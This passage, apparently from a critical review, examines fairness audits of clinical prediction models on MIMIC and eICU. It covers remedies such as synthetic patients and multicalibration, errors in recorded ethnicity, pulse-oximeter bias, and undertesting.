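| Urgent | Elective | +0.7 | −0.1 | −1.1 | +0.7 | +0.6 | +0.9 |
| Urgent | Emergency | +0.5 | −4.2 | −1.8 | +0.7 | +1.6 | −0.1 |
| Urgent | Urgent | +0.2 | −1.2 | +1.8 | 0.0 | +0.1 | +0.4 |

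The largest change is the 4.2-point fall among urgent patients after the team added emergency patients. One of the paper's tables lists this fall for Black patients, and two others list it for Asian patients. The cohort has only 17 Black and 12 Asian patients among urgent admissions, so the fall amounts to less than one patient either way. Results for White patients, the only group large enough for a reasonably stable estimate in every row, never changed by more than 0.9 points.

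The team also appears to have used some urgent patients more than once. The baseline alone needs 1,400 patients, but the cohort has only 746 urgent ones, and the paper lists 16 Asian patients among those added from the urgent source. If copies of the same patient ended up in both the training and test sets, the model would look more accurate for urgent patients than it is.

### Adding synthetic patients

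A team that can't get more real patients can generate synthetic ones. *Improving medical machine learning models with generative balancing for equity and excellence* (Theodorou, Danek and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for this called FairPlay. It trains a language model on patients' records to generate new records for a given ethnic group and outcome, then adds enough synthetic patients to make every combination of group and outcome as large as the largest. For example, if a dataset had 100,000 white survivors and 500 Asian patients who died, FairPlay would add 99,500 synthetic Asian patients who died. An ordinary mortality model then trains on the real and synthetic patients together.

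Theodorou and colleagues tested five types of model on 164,864 patients from eICU and 190,252 from MIMIC-IV. MIMIC-IV has only 65,366 ICU patients, so at least about two-thirds of the patients they took from it must never have been in an ICU. The team measured performance with the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value and is high only when both are high. The table shows F1 before and after the team added synthetic patients to balance the numbers of deaths and survivors.

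| | eICU, real data | eICU, with FairPlay | MIMIC-IV, real data | MIMIC-IV, with FairPlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.180 | 0.292 | 0.112 | 0.128 |
| Logistic regression | 0.453 | 0.498 | 0.389 | 0.401 |
| Neural network | 0.486 | 0.494 | 0.428 | 0.442 |
| Random forest | 0.272 | 0.487 | 0.150 | 0.266 |
| XGBoost | 0.490 | 0.513 | 0.400 | 0.407 |
| Average | 0.376 | 0.457 | 0.296 | 0.329 |

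FairPlay raised F1 for every model in both databases, by an average of 21.5% in eICU and 11.1% in MIMIC-IV. But the random forest accounts for more than half of the total gain in eICU and about 70% in MIMIC-IV. XGBoost, the best model in eICU, gained 0.023 in F1 there and 0.007 in MIMIC-IV.

The AUROC did not improve, so the models ranked patients no better than before. F1 probably rose because a model trained mostly on survivors rarely predicts a risk above 50%, so it flags few patients at that cut-off. After training on equal numbers of deaths and survivors, it predicts higher risks and flags more. A hospital could get much the same effect just by lowering the cut-off. In eICU, discarding survivors until the outcomes balanced gave the random forest the same F1 as FairPlay, 0.487.

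The evidence on fairness is mixed. Theodorou and colleagues tested age and gender on eICU, but race and insurance only on MIMIC-IV. They measured fairness with the ratio of the minority groups' F1 to the majority group's, which is 1 when the scores are equal, and with the Theil index, which is 0 when the groups' scores are identical and rises as they become more unequal.

| | Ratio, real data | Ratio, with FairPlay | Theil index, real data | Theil index, with FairPlay |
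|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age (eICU) | 0.772 | 1.038 | 0.0137 | 0.0026 |
| Gender (eICU) | 0.971 | 0.991 | 0.1566 | 0.0519 |
| Race (MIMIC-IV) | 1.217 | 1.197 | 0.0106 | 0.0105 |
| Insurance (MIMIC-IV) | 0.907 | 0.923 | 0.0015 | 0.0011 |

Both measures improved in all four experiments, but they barely improved for race. The original models' F1 was already about 22% higher for the minority groups than for white patients, so FairPlay slightly reduced an advantage for minority patients. That advantage may not mean much, because F1 tends to be higher in groups with higher death rates, even if the model ranks patients equally well in each group. The improvement is clear for age, but the gender result depends partly on a tiny group of patients with other or unknown gender.

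The models also used information that a doctor would not have when a prediction is useful. Their inputs were diagnosis codes and laboratory results from the whole hospital stay, including tests from a patient's last hours. The results therefore don't show whether FairPlay would help a model that has only the first day's data.

### Correcting predictions for intersections

A remedy that targets Black patients as one group and women as another can still leave Black women with poor predictions. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* tested how much this matters, using 160,016 emergency department visits from the same Boston hospital as the rest of MIMIC-IV. The outcome was hospital admission rather than ICU death, and 47,283 visits (29.5%) ended in admission.

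Using admissions as the outcome gives the study far more events than an audit of deaths could have. Black patients had 5,727 admissions in these data, about 16 times the 349 ICU deaths among Black patients in the cohort of Ellen and colleagues. But staff decide whom to admit, so even a perfectly calibrated model would predict what doctors did, which may differ from what patients needed. Staff admitted white patients in 39% of their visits and Black patients in 14%.

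The team's first remedy, multicalibration, adjusts a model's predictions after training. The algorithm sorts the patients in each group into bands of predicted risk, such as 0% to 10%. If a band's average prediction differs from its observed admission rate by more than a set tolerance, here one percentage point, the algorithm shifts the band's predictions. It repeats this until every band in every large enough group is within the tolerance.

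The second remedy changes the training. It searches for models that have both high overall accuracy and a low false-negative rate in the group where the model misses the largest share of admissions. Making predictions worse for a well-served group can reduce a penalty for unequal groups, but it does not lower this false-negative rate.

The team applied each remedy once to ethnic groups and genders separately and once to their intersections, such as Black women, then measured the average calibration error across the intersections. Calibration error is the average distance between predicted risk and the observed admission rate.

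| | No remedy | Each attribute separately | Intersections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, MIMIC-IV | 0.083 | 0.074 (−11.3%) | 0.065 (−22.3%) |
| Calibration error, Boston Children's Hospital | 0.111 | 0.086 (−22.6%) | 0.080 (−28.3%) |
| False-negative rate, MIMIC-IV | 0.142 | 0.132 (−6.8%) | 0.125 (−11.9%) |

In MIMIC-IV, correcting for intersections of attributes improved calibration twice as much as correcting for each attribute separately, but the absolute gain was small. The average error fell from 8.3 to 6.5 percentage points, and about 0.9 points of that drop came from using intersections. The remaining error is several times the one-point tolerance, probably because corrections that fit the training patients closely fit new patients less well. The model also missed 17 fewer patients for every 1,000 who needed a bed, and ten of those 17 came from treating the attributes separately.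 The AUROC stayed at 0.85.

The evidence is stronger for Black women than for American Indian and Alaska Native men. For Black women, the calibration error was 0.102 with separate attributes and 0.089 with intersections, and the two intervals barely touch. For American Indian and Alaska Native men, it fell from 0.119 to 0.097, but the intervals overlapped widely (0.060 to 0.163 and 0.033 to 0.159). That group made about 0.1% of visits, so half the data would include only about 80 of their visits. The team reports p < 0.001 for both groups, but its test, like several described earlier, is flawed because it compares 100 random splits of the same visits.

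Multicalibration requires each patient's recorded ethnicity and gender to make the correction, so a hospital using it would have to accept that two patients with identical measurements can get different predicted risks. The correction is also limited by the quality of those records.

### How the cut-off changes the result

*Beyond Demographic Balance* compared several remedies on the same ICU mortality model. One was the balanced retraining that produced the subgroup results described earlier. Another removed ethnicity, gender and insurance from the inputs, and a third reweighted the training data to give some patients more influence than others. The paper also tested temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant to correct overconfident predictions.

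Reweighting reduced false positives almost to zero in every demographic group, but it also reduced sensitivity. Median sensitivity was roughly 15% to 45% across the ethnic groups, compared with 70% to 96% for the other versions of the model. The reweighted model therefore missed more than half of the deaths, although its accuracy and AUROC were high. It would have ranked best in an audit that checked only false positives.

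The reweighted model's high AUROC and low sensitivity suggest that it ranks patients well but gives most of them a risk below the 50% cut-off. Its sensitivity is close to that of the MIMIC-III benchmark model, which flagged 25.5% of deaths when Röösli and colleagues tested it at the same cut-off. The unaltered model in this study flagged 23% to 31% of survivors across the insurance groups, far more than a calibrated model would at 50%. Much of the difference between the remedies may therefore come from differences in their overall level of predicted risk, and a lower cut-off might restore most of the reweighted model's sensitivity. To compare the remedies fairly, the team could have set each version's cut-off so that all versions flagged the same share of patients.

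Retraining the final layers on balanced intersections had a milder effect. The false-positive rate fell from about 31% to 23% for patients on Medicare and from 23% to 18% for those on Medicaid, while sensitivity stayed around 80% or higher. Balancing discards most of the data because it cuts every intersection to the size of the smallest. If the training set had the same mix of patients as the test set, the smallest intersection would have about 37 stays and the balanced set about 1,100, out of 17,883. The new layers have almost 200,000 weights, so the result may depend a lot on which stays the team drew.

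Removing the demographic inputs had less effect, as expected if the other inputs carry similar information. Temperature scaling cannot change which patients a model flags at a 50% cut-off, because dividing a raw score by a positive number never changes its sign. Any difference in sensitivity or false positives between the scaled and unscaled models at that cut-off would have to come from something else, such as a new training run.

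A remedy can also affect patients it doesn't target. In their June 2026 preprint *Single-axis fairness interventions produce asymmetric cross-axis effects in clinical prediction*, Yoon and Kwak applied remedies for race and for gender separately to mortality prediction on MIMIC-IV. According to *Beyond Demographic Balance*, remedies aimed at one attribute also changed results for the other, and the conclusions depended on the metric. An auditor testing a remedy for ethnic gaps should therefore also check gender, age and insurance.

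### Which results repeat across both databases

Only two of these studies tested remedies for ethnic gaps on both a MIMIC database and eICU.

| Study | Ethnicity tested in MIMIC | Ethnicity tested in eICU | Result in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfohl and colleagues, 2022 | Yes (MIMIC-III) | Yes | No remedy beat ordinary training |
| Tan and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Adding more of a group's patients did not reliably help it |
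| Theodorou and colleagues | Yes | No | Higher F1 overall, no ethnic result to compare |
| *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing* | Yes | No | None, but calibration also improved at a children's hospital |
| *Beyond Demographic Balance* | Yes | No | None |

Both results on ethnicity that repeat are negative, but small groups make a negative result likely even when a remedy works a little. Pfohl and colleagues' finding is the stronger of the two because they used thousands of test patients from each ICU database instead of a few hundred from each hospital. In Tan and colleagues' study, the MIMIC-IV half adds little to the eICU half.

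FairPlay's higher F1 is the positive result that repeats, and it probably comes mostly from flagging more patients. No remedy in these studies clearly narrowed an ethnic gap in both databases.

Multicalibration is the most promising candidate for such a test, because it improved calibration at two Boston hospitals without lowering the AUROC. eICU has far more deaths among Black and Hispanic patients than MIMIC-IV, so a team could fit the corrections at some eICU hospitals and measure calibration at others. This would also show whether a correction learned at one hospital works at another, which the Boston study could not show because it trained and tested within each hospital.

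## How ethnicity is recorded and what its errors do to an audit

Multicalibration, like every audit by ethnicity, relies on the ethnicity recorded for each patient. If that label is wrong or missing for some patients, the audit compares the wrong sets of patients, and the gap it measures between groups can be too small or too large.

### Where the label comes from

MIMIC-IV takes ethnicity from the hospital's admission, discharge and transfer system, which tracks patients' movements. MIMIC's documentation adds little except that staff record ethnicity again at each admission. In *A Critical Look at a Critical Care Dataset*, Barlas (2025) argues that the documentation is inadequate. She points out that it doesn't specify whether a patient's gender came from an identity document, the patient's own answer or a staff member's guess. It is also unclear which of these sources was used for ethnicity.

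For *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance*, Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023) asked the MIMIC team how race is recorded. The team replied that staff mainly collect race when they register a patient, and that it knew of no change in the method over the years.

Researchers describe the ethnicity label differently. Movva and colleagues and *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* call it self-reported. Ellen and colleagues call it administratively recorded and warn that it may not match how patients identify themselves. Each description could be right for some patients, because a clerk may ask one patient and guess for another. MIMIC-IV has entries for "unable to obtain" and "patient declined", which suggests that staff are supposed to ask, but no column shows who gave the answer.

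The eICU documentation lists the six ethnicity options but does not explain how staff at the 208 hospitals choose among them.

### How often the label is wrong

No published study seems to have checked the labels in MIMIC-IV or eICU against patients' own answers. Outside researchers cannot, because they promise not to identify anyone. The available evidence about label accuracy comes from other records.

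The review *Knowledge Architecture for Race and Ethnic Group Defining in Learning Health Systems* cites a study by Klinger and colleagues that compared race and ethnicity in electronic records with patients' self-reports. The records correctly identified 70.9% of Black patients and 83.8% of Hispanic patients. They mislabelled only 1.2% of non-Black patients as Black and 0.2% of non-Hispanic patients as Hispanic.

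Even rare labelling errors matter when a group is small. Suppose 100 of a hospital's 1,000 patients are Black, and staff label 71 of them as Black, along with about 11 of the other 900 patients. About 13% of the patients labelled Black would not be Black, and 29% of Black patients would be recorded in another group.

The same review describes clerks who judged race by looking at the patient or had no standard way of asking. Their records undercounted some groups, overcounted others and used the category "other" too often.

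*Assessing the accuracy of electronic health record gender identity and REaL data* reports a survey at one academic medical centre. The recorded race differed from the patient's own answer in 13% of 117 cases, and the recorded ethnicity differed in 6%. With so few patients, the true error rate for race could plausibly be from 8% to 20%. The survey included only people well enough to answer questions, so labels may be less accurate in an ICU.

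An error rate for ethnicity labels at one hospital may not apply to another. *Race and Ethnicity Misclassification in Hospital Discharge Data*, a study of Florida records, found that accuracy varied widely between hospitals and warned against using statewide figures to judge any one of them. An eICU audit probably combines good ethnicity labels from some hospitals with poor ones from others.

### Patients with more than one label

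According to the MIMIC-III documentation, a patient's details occasionally change between admissions, which is reasonable for marital status but "less reasonable" for ethnicity.

The University of Michigan's *Same ER. Same patient. Different visit. Different race and ethnicity?* covers people who sought emergency care at least twice at the same hospital or health system in Michigan. Staff had recorded a different race or ethnicity on different visits for 1.7% of adults and 7% of children. A low overall rate can hide a much higher rate in a small group. For example, if 17 of 1,000 patients have conflicting labels and all 17 belong to a group of 100, 17% of that group's labels are unreliable.

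An auditor needs a rule for patients with more than one recorded race. OHDSI, a community that develops data standards for health records, recommends using the latest entry unless another approach suits the data better, according to *Multiple race solution?*, a thread on its forum. The other entries go into a separate table.

This rule can distort a mortality audit, because only survivors can come back. Suppose 100 patients arrive too ill to state their ethnicity. Thirty die, and 35 of the 70 survivors return later and state it. Under the rule, those 35 leave the unknown group but the 30 who died stay in it, so its death rate rises from 30% to 46%. The ethnic groups that gain the 35 survivors appear to have slightly lower death rates than they really did.

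Choosing each patient's most frequent label causes the same problem. An auditor can avoid it by using only labels from the admission under study and earlier ones. This works in MIMIC-IV but not always in eICU, which does not show the order of hospitalisations within a year.

### Patients with no label

The SOFA-2 audit by Ellen and colleagues included 9,163 patients of unknown ethnicity, 14.3% of the cohort. Staff had recorded that these patients' ethnicity was unknown, that they could not obtain it, or that the patient had declined to give it.

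| | Patients | ICU death rate | Median SOFA-2 score | Median days in ICU | AUROC | Calibration intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 64,015 | 7.2% | 4 | 1.9 | 0.77 | 0.00 |
| White | 42,338 | 6.0% | 4 | 1.9 | 0.77 | −0.18 |
| Unknown ethnicity | 9,163 | 14.1% | 5 | 2.2 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Unknown language | 347 | 23.1% | 5 | 2.1 | 0.74 | 1.14 |

The calibration intercept measures how far the predicted risks are from the actual ones. A positive value means more patients died than the score predicted. An intercept of 0.65 means the odds of death were about 1.9 times the predicted odds, so a patient with a predicted risk of 10% would have an actual risk of about 18%.

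These patients' median SOFA-2 score was one point higher, but that does not explain the intercept, which compares their deaths with the number their scores predicted. Something SOFA-2 does not capture must account for the extra deaths.

Ellen and colleagues suggest that some patients were too ill for staff to complete their records, or that the group without a recorded ethnicity includes more people from vulnerable populations. A patient who arrives unconscious cannot report their ethnicity and may have no relative there to do it for them. If staff record ethnicity only once a patient recovers, patients who die early are left without a label. Death would then cause the missing label, producing a high death rate among unlabelled patients at any given score.

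*Bias Delayed* found similar delays in the records of more than 5 million primary care patients in the United States. Race and ethnicity were often recorded late, and the rate of reporting varied between groups.

#### Leaving these patients out

Some audits exclude patients of unknown ethnicity, as Meng and colleagues did on MIMIC-IV. In the SOFA-2 cohort, excluding them would remove 14% of patients but 28% of deaths, and lower the death rate from 7.2% to 6.0%. Ellen and colleagues warn that excluding such patients may remove those at highest risk.

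Excluding patients of unknown ethnicity would also remove deaths from the groups being compared. If the unknown group had the same ethnic mix as everyone else, nearly 140 of its deaths would be among Black patients, in addition to the 349 that staff recorded. If a model flagged 80% of the 349 recorded deaths but only 60% of the unlabelled ones, its true sensitivity for Black patients would be about 74%, but the audit would measure 80%.

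If the same thing happened among white patients, both figures would be too high and the gap between them would be about right. But if white patients rarely lacked a label, the model's true sensitivity for them would be about 80%. The audit would then report no gap when the true gap was about 6 points.

An auditor cannot tell from the data alone how large this effect is. The death rate among Black patients would be 2.5% if every unlabelled survivor were Black and every unlabelled patient who died were not, and 23% in the opposite case. Narrowing this range requires assumptions about who the unlabelled patients are.

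#### Merging them into "Other"

Other studies keep patients with no recorded ethnicity but combine them with small ethnic groups. Tan and colleagues probably did this for MIMIC-IV, since they list no unknown group and their "Other" group makes up 43% of urgent admissions but only 14% of emergency and elective ones. Urgent patients are often transferred from other hospitals and may arrive sedated and without family, so more of them plausibly lack a recorded ethnicity.

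In the SOFA-2 cohort, merging patients of unknown ethnicity into "Other" would raise that group's death rate from 6.2% to 12.4%, and they would make up 79% of the merged group. A reader might take a poor result for "Other" as evidence about Native American, Pacific Islander or multiracial patients, when it would mostly concern patients whose ethnicity was not recorded.

An auditor using MIMIC-IV can avoid this by reporting unknown patients as a separate group. This is impossible in eICU because Other/Unknown is a single option, which covers 5.9% of stays.

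### Broad categories

A correct ethnicity label can still be too broad. Movva and colleagues studied this using 418,000 emergency department visits by 201,000 patients at Beth Israel Deaconess, where staff can enter either a broad group, such as "Asian", or a narrower one, such as "Asian - Chinese". The researchers divided patients into four broad groups (white, Black, Hispanic and Asian) and 26 narrower ones, treating patients with only a broad label as a separate narrow group.

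Narrower ethnicity labels are more common for some groups than others. The share of visits with only a broad label was 92% for white patients, 83% for Black patients, 39% for Asian patients and 9% for Hispanic patients.

The team predicted hospital admission, a return to the emergency department within 72 hours, and a critical outcome (death in hospital or a move to the ICU within 12 hours). They tested two existing scores based on vital signs and trained a logistic regression model for each outcome. They measured AUROC, the false-positive rate, the false-negative rate and the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends partly on how common the outcome is.

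For each measure, the study compared the spread of results among the four broad groups with the average spread among the narrower groups inside them. The spread inside the broad groups was larger in nine of the 12 combinations of outcome and measure, sometimes more than twice as large. For example, the model predicted admission worse for Colombian and Mexican patients than for Hispanic patients overall, and better for Salvadoran patients. For all three outcomes, its predictions were worse for Brazilian patients, whom the study counted as white, than for white patients overall.

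Small groups give noisier results, and that noise alone could create a spread. The researchers checked this by shrinking the broad groups to the average size of the narrower ones, and the same nine combinations still showed more spread inside the broad groups. Their significance tests are less convincing because the tests use 1,000 overlapping random splits of the same visits, which probably makes the intervals too narrow.

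Group size did not explain which narrower groups had poor predictions of admission or critical outcomes. The groups differed in how often the outcomes occurred, which illnesses patients had, and how strongly a given measurement predicted the outcome. Black patients with a more specific label, such as Cape Verdean or Caribbean, had fewer chronic conditions than those with only the broad label. Movva and colleagues suggest that more of the patients with specific labels may have been immigrants, who are often healthier than people born in the United States.

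The differences were less consistent for the critical outcome, which is the closest to ICU mortality, than for the other two. ICU data also have too few deaths to repeat most of the analysis. The last column of the table estimates how the 133 deaths among Asian patients in the SOFA-2 cohort would divide if the ICU had the same mix of patients as the emergency department.

| Label | Emergency patients | Emergency visits | Estimated ICU deaths |
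|---|---|---|---|
| Asian, nothing more specific | 4,997 | 7,215 | 59 |
| Chinese | 4,027 | 7,271 | 48 |
| Indian | 859 | 1,549 | 10 |
| Southeast Asian | 828 | 1,512 | 10 |
| Korean | 500 | 774 | 6 |

Six deaths are too few to show much about how well a model predicts deaths among Korean patients. An audit could still report the broad group's result and warn that it may not apply to everyone in the group.

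Researchers also have to decide which broad group each narrower one belongs to. Movva and colleagues followed US Census guidelines in counting Brazilian and Portuguese patients as white, and acknowledge that some people dispute this. Moving the 820 Brazilian patients to the Hispanic group would enlarge it by 6% but hardly change the white group of 126,000. Two audits of the same data can therefore include different patients in the Hispanic group.

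These choices don't arise in eICU, because its ethnicity list has no categories narrower than "Asian" or "Hispanic". Auditors can't recover the missing detail, so they can't use eICU to test whether the Boston pattern holds at other hospitals.

### How wrong labels change a gap

Suppose a mortality model flags 80% of deaths in a reference group and 70% in a minority group, a true gap of 10 points. A fifth of the patients labelled as the minority group actually belong to the reference group. The sensitivity that the audit measures for the minority group is then a mixture:

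$$0.8 \times 70\% + 0.2 \times 80\% = 72\%$$

The gap appears to be 8 points. If some minority patients are also in the reference group, it shrinks further:

$$\text{observed gap} = \text{true gap} \times (1 - a - b)$$

Among patients who died, *a* is the share of those labelled as the minority group who actually belong to the reference group, and *b* is the share of those labelled as the reference group who actually belong to the minority group. The formula also works for the false-positive rate, with survivors in place of patients who died. It is not exact for AUROC, which compares pairs of patients.

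In a hospital where 10% of patients are Black and 70% are white, and all errors are swaps between those two groups, Klinger's error rates would make *a* about 13% and *b* about 4%. A 10-point gap would then appear as about 8.3 points.

A smaller gap is also harder to detect. If the gap appears as 8 points instead of 10, an audit needs about 440 deaths in each group instead of 290.

An auditor who knows the error rates *a* and *b* can divide the observed gap by (1 − *a* − *b*) to recover the true gap. The confidence interval widens by the same factor, so the correction does not make the gap easier to detect. For MIMIC-IV and eICU, the error rates would also have to come from other hospitals.

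#### When errors widen a gap

The formula assumes that mislabelled patients are typical of their true group. When they are not, the errors can make a gap look larger than it is.

Suppose 100 minority patients die and the model flags 70 of them, while it flags 80% of deaths in the reference group. Staff have recorded 30 of the 100 as reference patients, perhaps because they spoke fluent English, and the model flags 24 of those 30. Of the 70 still recorded as minority patients, the model flags only 46, or 66%. The reference group's sensitivity stays at 80% because 24 of 30 is also 80%, so the audit measures a gap of 14 points when the true gap is 10. The model could plausibly flag a higher share of the mislabelled patients because SOFA-2 ranked patients who spoke English more accurately than those who did not.

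Errors can also create a gap where none exists. Suppose a model flags 80% of deaths in both groups, but staff guess the ethnicity of patients who cannot speak. Of 100 deaths labelled as the minority group, 20 are actually reference-group patients who arrived unconscious. The model flags 10 of those 20 and 64 of the other 80, so its sensitivity for the minority group appears to be 74%.

Misclassification in real records can make a group's rate look too high or too low. In the Florida study of severe childbirth complications, it made the statewide rate look too high for American Indian and Alaska Native patients. At the hospital level, it made rates look too low for white, Hispanic, and Asian and Pacific Islander patients, especially Hispanic patients. Evidence for Action's *Evaluating the impact of discordant and missing demographic information* describes how researchers linked health records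 to Census data. The two sources often disagreed about the same person's race or ethnicity and led to different conclusions about health disparities. One likely cause was that intake forms ask the question differently.

### What dataset makers could document

*Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) sets out 29 recommendations from STANDING Together, an international project on bias in health data. Some are for people who create datasets and the rest are for people who use them. More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed. Tom Pollard, who led the team that published eICU, co-wrote the paper.

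STANDING Together's *Recommendations for Diversity, Inclusivity, and Generalisability in Artificial Intelligence Health Technologies* says dataset makers should be open about who is in the data and what its limitations are, and should document known or potential bias. This covers any attribute that may be linked to health, including race, ethnicity and language. Alderman and colleagues note that a dataset can hide a group through unknown values, "other" or mixed categories, and the removal of people who don't fit the available options. All three have happened in audits of MIMIC-IV or eICU.

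Alderman and colleagues also want readers to treat missing documentation as a limitation in itself. By that standard, the missing documentation on ethnicity is a limitation of both databases. Barlas recommends that dataset makers ask the hospital how it collected any demographic data they import.

For MIMIC-IV, it would help to know who asks patients about their ethnicity, which options the form offers, what staff enter for an unconscious patient, and whether they correct that entry later. Movva and colleagues had to contact the MIMIC team just to learn that most entries come from registration.

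## Biases in the measurements, the outcomes and the choice of patients

An audit can be unreliable even if its ethnicity labels are correct. It compares a model's predictions with hospital records, which may contain wrong oxygen levels, miss diagnoses or omit deaths that happen elsewhere. Such errors distort the measured gap between groups when they are more common in one group. The choice of patients can also affect the result, because the comparison leaves out people who never reach intensive care.

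### Pulse oximeters

A pulse oximeter estimates how much oxygen the blood is carrying by shining light through a finger. Skin pigment affects how much light gets through, so the device tends to read too high on darker skin. Staff have to test blood from an artery to get an accurate figure.

Wong, Charpignon and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of Discrepancies Between Pulse Oximetry and Arterial Oxygen Saturation Measurements*, matched the first arterial blood test in each hospital visit with an oximeter reading from the previous five minutes. This gave 87,971 pairs from MIMIC-III, MIMIC-IV, eICU and two health systems in Atlanta. They counted a patient as having hidden hypoxaemia if the oximeter showed an oxygen saturation of at least 88% but the blood test showed less than 88%, which is dangerously low. The table shows how often this happened.

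| Oximeter reading | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88–92% | 22.8% | 26.1% | 28.3% | 24.2% |
| 93–96% | 6.5% | 10.9% | 6.6% | 6.8% |
| 97–100% | 2.7% | 4.3% | 4.5% | 2.6% |
| All readings | 4.9% | 6.9% | 6.0% | 4.9% |

When the oximeter showed 93% to 96%, Black patients were about 1.7 times as likely as white patients to have dangerously low oxygen. The figures for Hispanic and Asian patients at the lowest readings come from fewer than 200 patients each, so their differences from the figure for white patients could be due to chance.

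MIMIC and eICU supplied only a small part of the evidence about Black patients. *BOLD* (Matos, Struja and colleagues, 2024) paired readings from the three public databases in nearly the same way and got 4,783 pairs from Black patients, compared with 26,032 in the five databases together. Only 336 of the 4,783 came from MIMIC-IV. At the overall rate of 6.9%, about 23 of those 336 patients would have had hidden hypoxaemia, too few for an auditor to measure the problem well in MIMIC-IV alone.

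#### The effect on an audit

An oximeter reading that is too high makes a patient look healthier than they are. A model that relies on these readings would tend to predict too few deaths among Black patients and to flag too few of those who die. Severity scores instead predict too many deaths among Black patients, which oximeter errors cannot explain.

Hidden hypoxaemia probably has only a small effect on a mortality audit. In the data of Wong and colleagues, 20.6% of Black patients with hidden hypoxaemia died in hospital, compared with 14.7% of other Black patients. The figures for white patients were 26.1% and 15.0%. Hidden hypoxaemia was 2 percentage points more common among Black patients. If it raises the risk of death by 6 to 11 points in any group, and a model misses all of that extra risk, the model would underestimate the death rate of Black patients by 0.1 to 0.2 points more than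 that of white patients. Few audits could detect an error that small when the death rate is about 15%. The measurement error matters much more if the model predicts low oxygen, because the outcome is then wrong too.

Low oxygen may also not have caused the extra deaths, because severe illness can both disturb the oximeter and kill the patient. To test whether the errors change treatment, Zhang, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care*, used MIMIC-IV and eICU to estimate how Black patients' treatment would have differed if their oxygen measurements had followed the pattern of otherwise similar white patients. The share of patients put on a ventilator hardly changed. The effect on time spent on the ventilator was larger, and its size differed between the two databases. These estimates assume that the records capture everything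 that affects both oxygen levels and the decision to ventilate, which is a strong assumption for hospital data.

A model can also infer a patient's ethnicity from oximeter readings. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs?*, matched 844 Black with 844 white eICU patients by age, gender, diagnosis and severity, then trained models to predict from vital signs which group a patient belonged to. With oximeter readings, heart rate and breathing rate, the AUROC was 0.72. It fell to 0.60 when arterial oxygen measurements replaced the oximeter readings. A model can therefore treat the groups differently without ethnicity among its inputs. Doing so may even let it partly compensate for the oximeter's error.

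#### Newer evidence on skin tone

All these studies use recorded ethnicity as a stand-in for skin colour. Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, instead measured the skin tone of 903 patients in 24 English ICUs with a handheld instrument. Oximeter readings were 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on darker skin than on lighter skin. When true oxygen saturation was 92% or less, the oximeter showed more than 94% in 7.6% to 62.2% of measurements on darker skin, depending on the device, and in 1.2% to 26.9% on lighter skin. The devices were fingertip models for home use, so these figures may not apply to the monitors used for patients in MIMIC-IV and eICU.

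Marlar, Knabe and colleagues (2024), however, found no clinically significant relationship between skin pigmentation and oximeter error at one centre in *Performance of pulse oximeters as a function of race*. They also found that skin colour varied widely within each race category, which makes ethnicity a poor basis for correcting readings.

#### Can an analyst correct the readings?

An analyst can use the arterial reading instead of the oximeter reading when a patient has both. But BOLD has only about 43,000 pairs of readings from eICU's 200,859 stays and fewer than 5,000 from MIMIC-IV, partly because it includes only readings taken within five minutes of each other.

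Subtracting a fixed amount from Black patients' oximeter readings works badly. *Racial Disparities in Pulse Oximetry Cannot Be Fixed With Race-Based Correction* (2022) reports that oximeters read too high by an average of 2.60 points for Black patients, 2.47 for Asian patients and 1.58 for white patients. The difference between groups grows as the readings fall, and errors also vary from one Black patient to the next, so one correction cannot suit every patient. Skin tone might support a better correction, but neither MIMIC nor eICU records it. *Skin tone and clinical dataset from a prospective trial* does include it, but for other patients.

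Supporters of the databases can point out that a model in use would receive the same faulty readings. An audit of predicted deaths that leaves the readings uncorrected therefore shows how the model would perform, at least while hospitals keep similar oximeters. The devices may change, since in January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on how manufacturers should test them, to replace its 2013 version. If newer devices are more accurate on darker skin, results from old readings will become less relevant. The records do not name the brand of oximeter, so auditors cannot group readings by brand. Matos and colleagues defend the databases on different grounds, arguing that open records let researchers measure the error and try to fix it.

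### Tests that some patients never get

Researchers could find hidden hypoxaemia only in patients who had an arterial blood test, and ethnic groups differed in how often they had one. Across the five databases, staff ordered the test in 5.6% of white patients' hospital visits, 3.4% of Asian patients', 2.8% of Black patients' and 1.9% of Hispanic patients'. Wong and colleagues report that the groups had similar organ failure scores when tested, so severity does not obviously explain the difference.

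However, these rates are weak evidence about MIMIC or eICU. They cover 3.6 million visits, fewer than a million of which could have come from the public databases. Most of the visits must come from Atlanta, and many of the Atlanta patients were never in an ICU.

Wong and colleagues think less testing hid some low oxygen in Asian, Black and Hispanic patients, so the true disparity may be larger than the one they measured. It could instead be smaller if doctors tested Black patients only when they looked especially ill, because the tested patients would then have more hidden hypoxaemia than the untested ones.

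#### Untested patients counted as healthy

Unequal testing can also bias the outcome when a test result defines it, as in many studies of sepsis, because researchers usually count an untested patient as not having the condition. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, call a difference in testing rates between groups "disparate censorship". In MIMIC-IV, they found different rates for Black and white patients on every test they examined except troponin T, which detects heart damage, and D-dimer, which helps to rule out blood clots.

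A difference in testing rates is not necessarily unfair, because one group may need a test more often. Chang and colleagues use "undertesting" only for groups that get fewer tests than others at the same level of risk.

Undertesting can make a model look better or worse than it is. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 patients, 20 of whom have a condition. In each group, a model correctly flags the 16 clearest cases and wrongly flags 8 of the 80 patients without the condition. Doctors test the 18 clearest cases in group A but only the 12 clearest in group B.

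| | Truth, both groups | Audit, group A | Audit, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 20 | 18 | 12 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 89% | 100% |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 9.8% | 13.6% |

The model's measured sensitivity is higher in the undertested group because doctors overlooked the same difficult cases that the model missed. The model also appears to raise more false alarms there because four patients it flagged correctly had no test to confirm the result.

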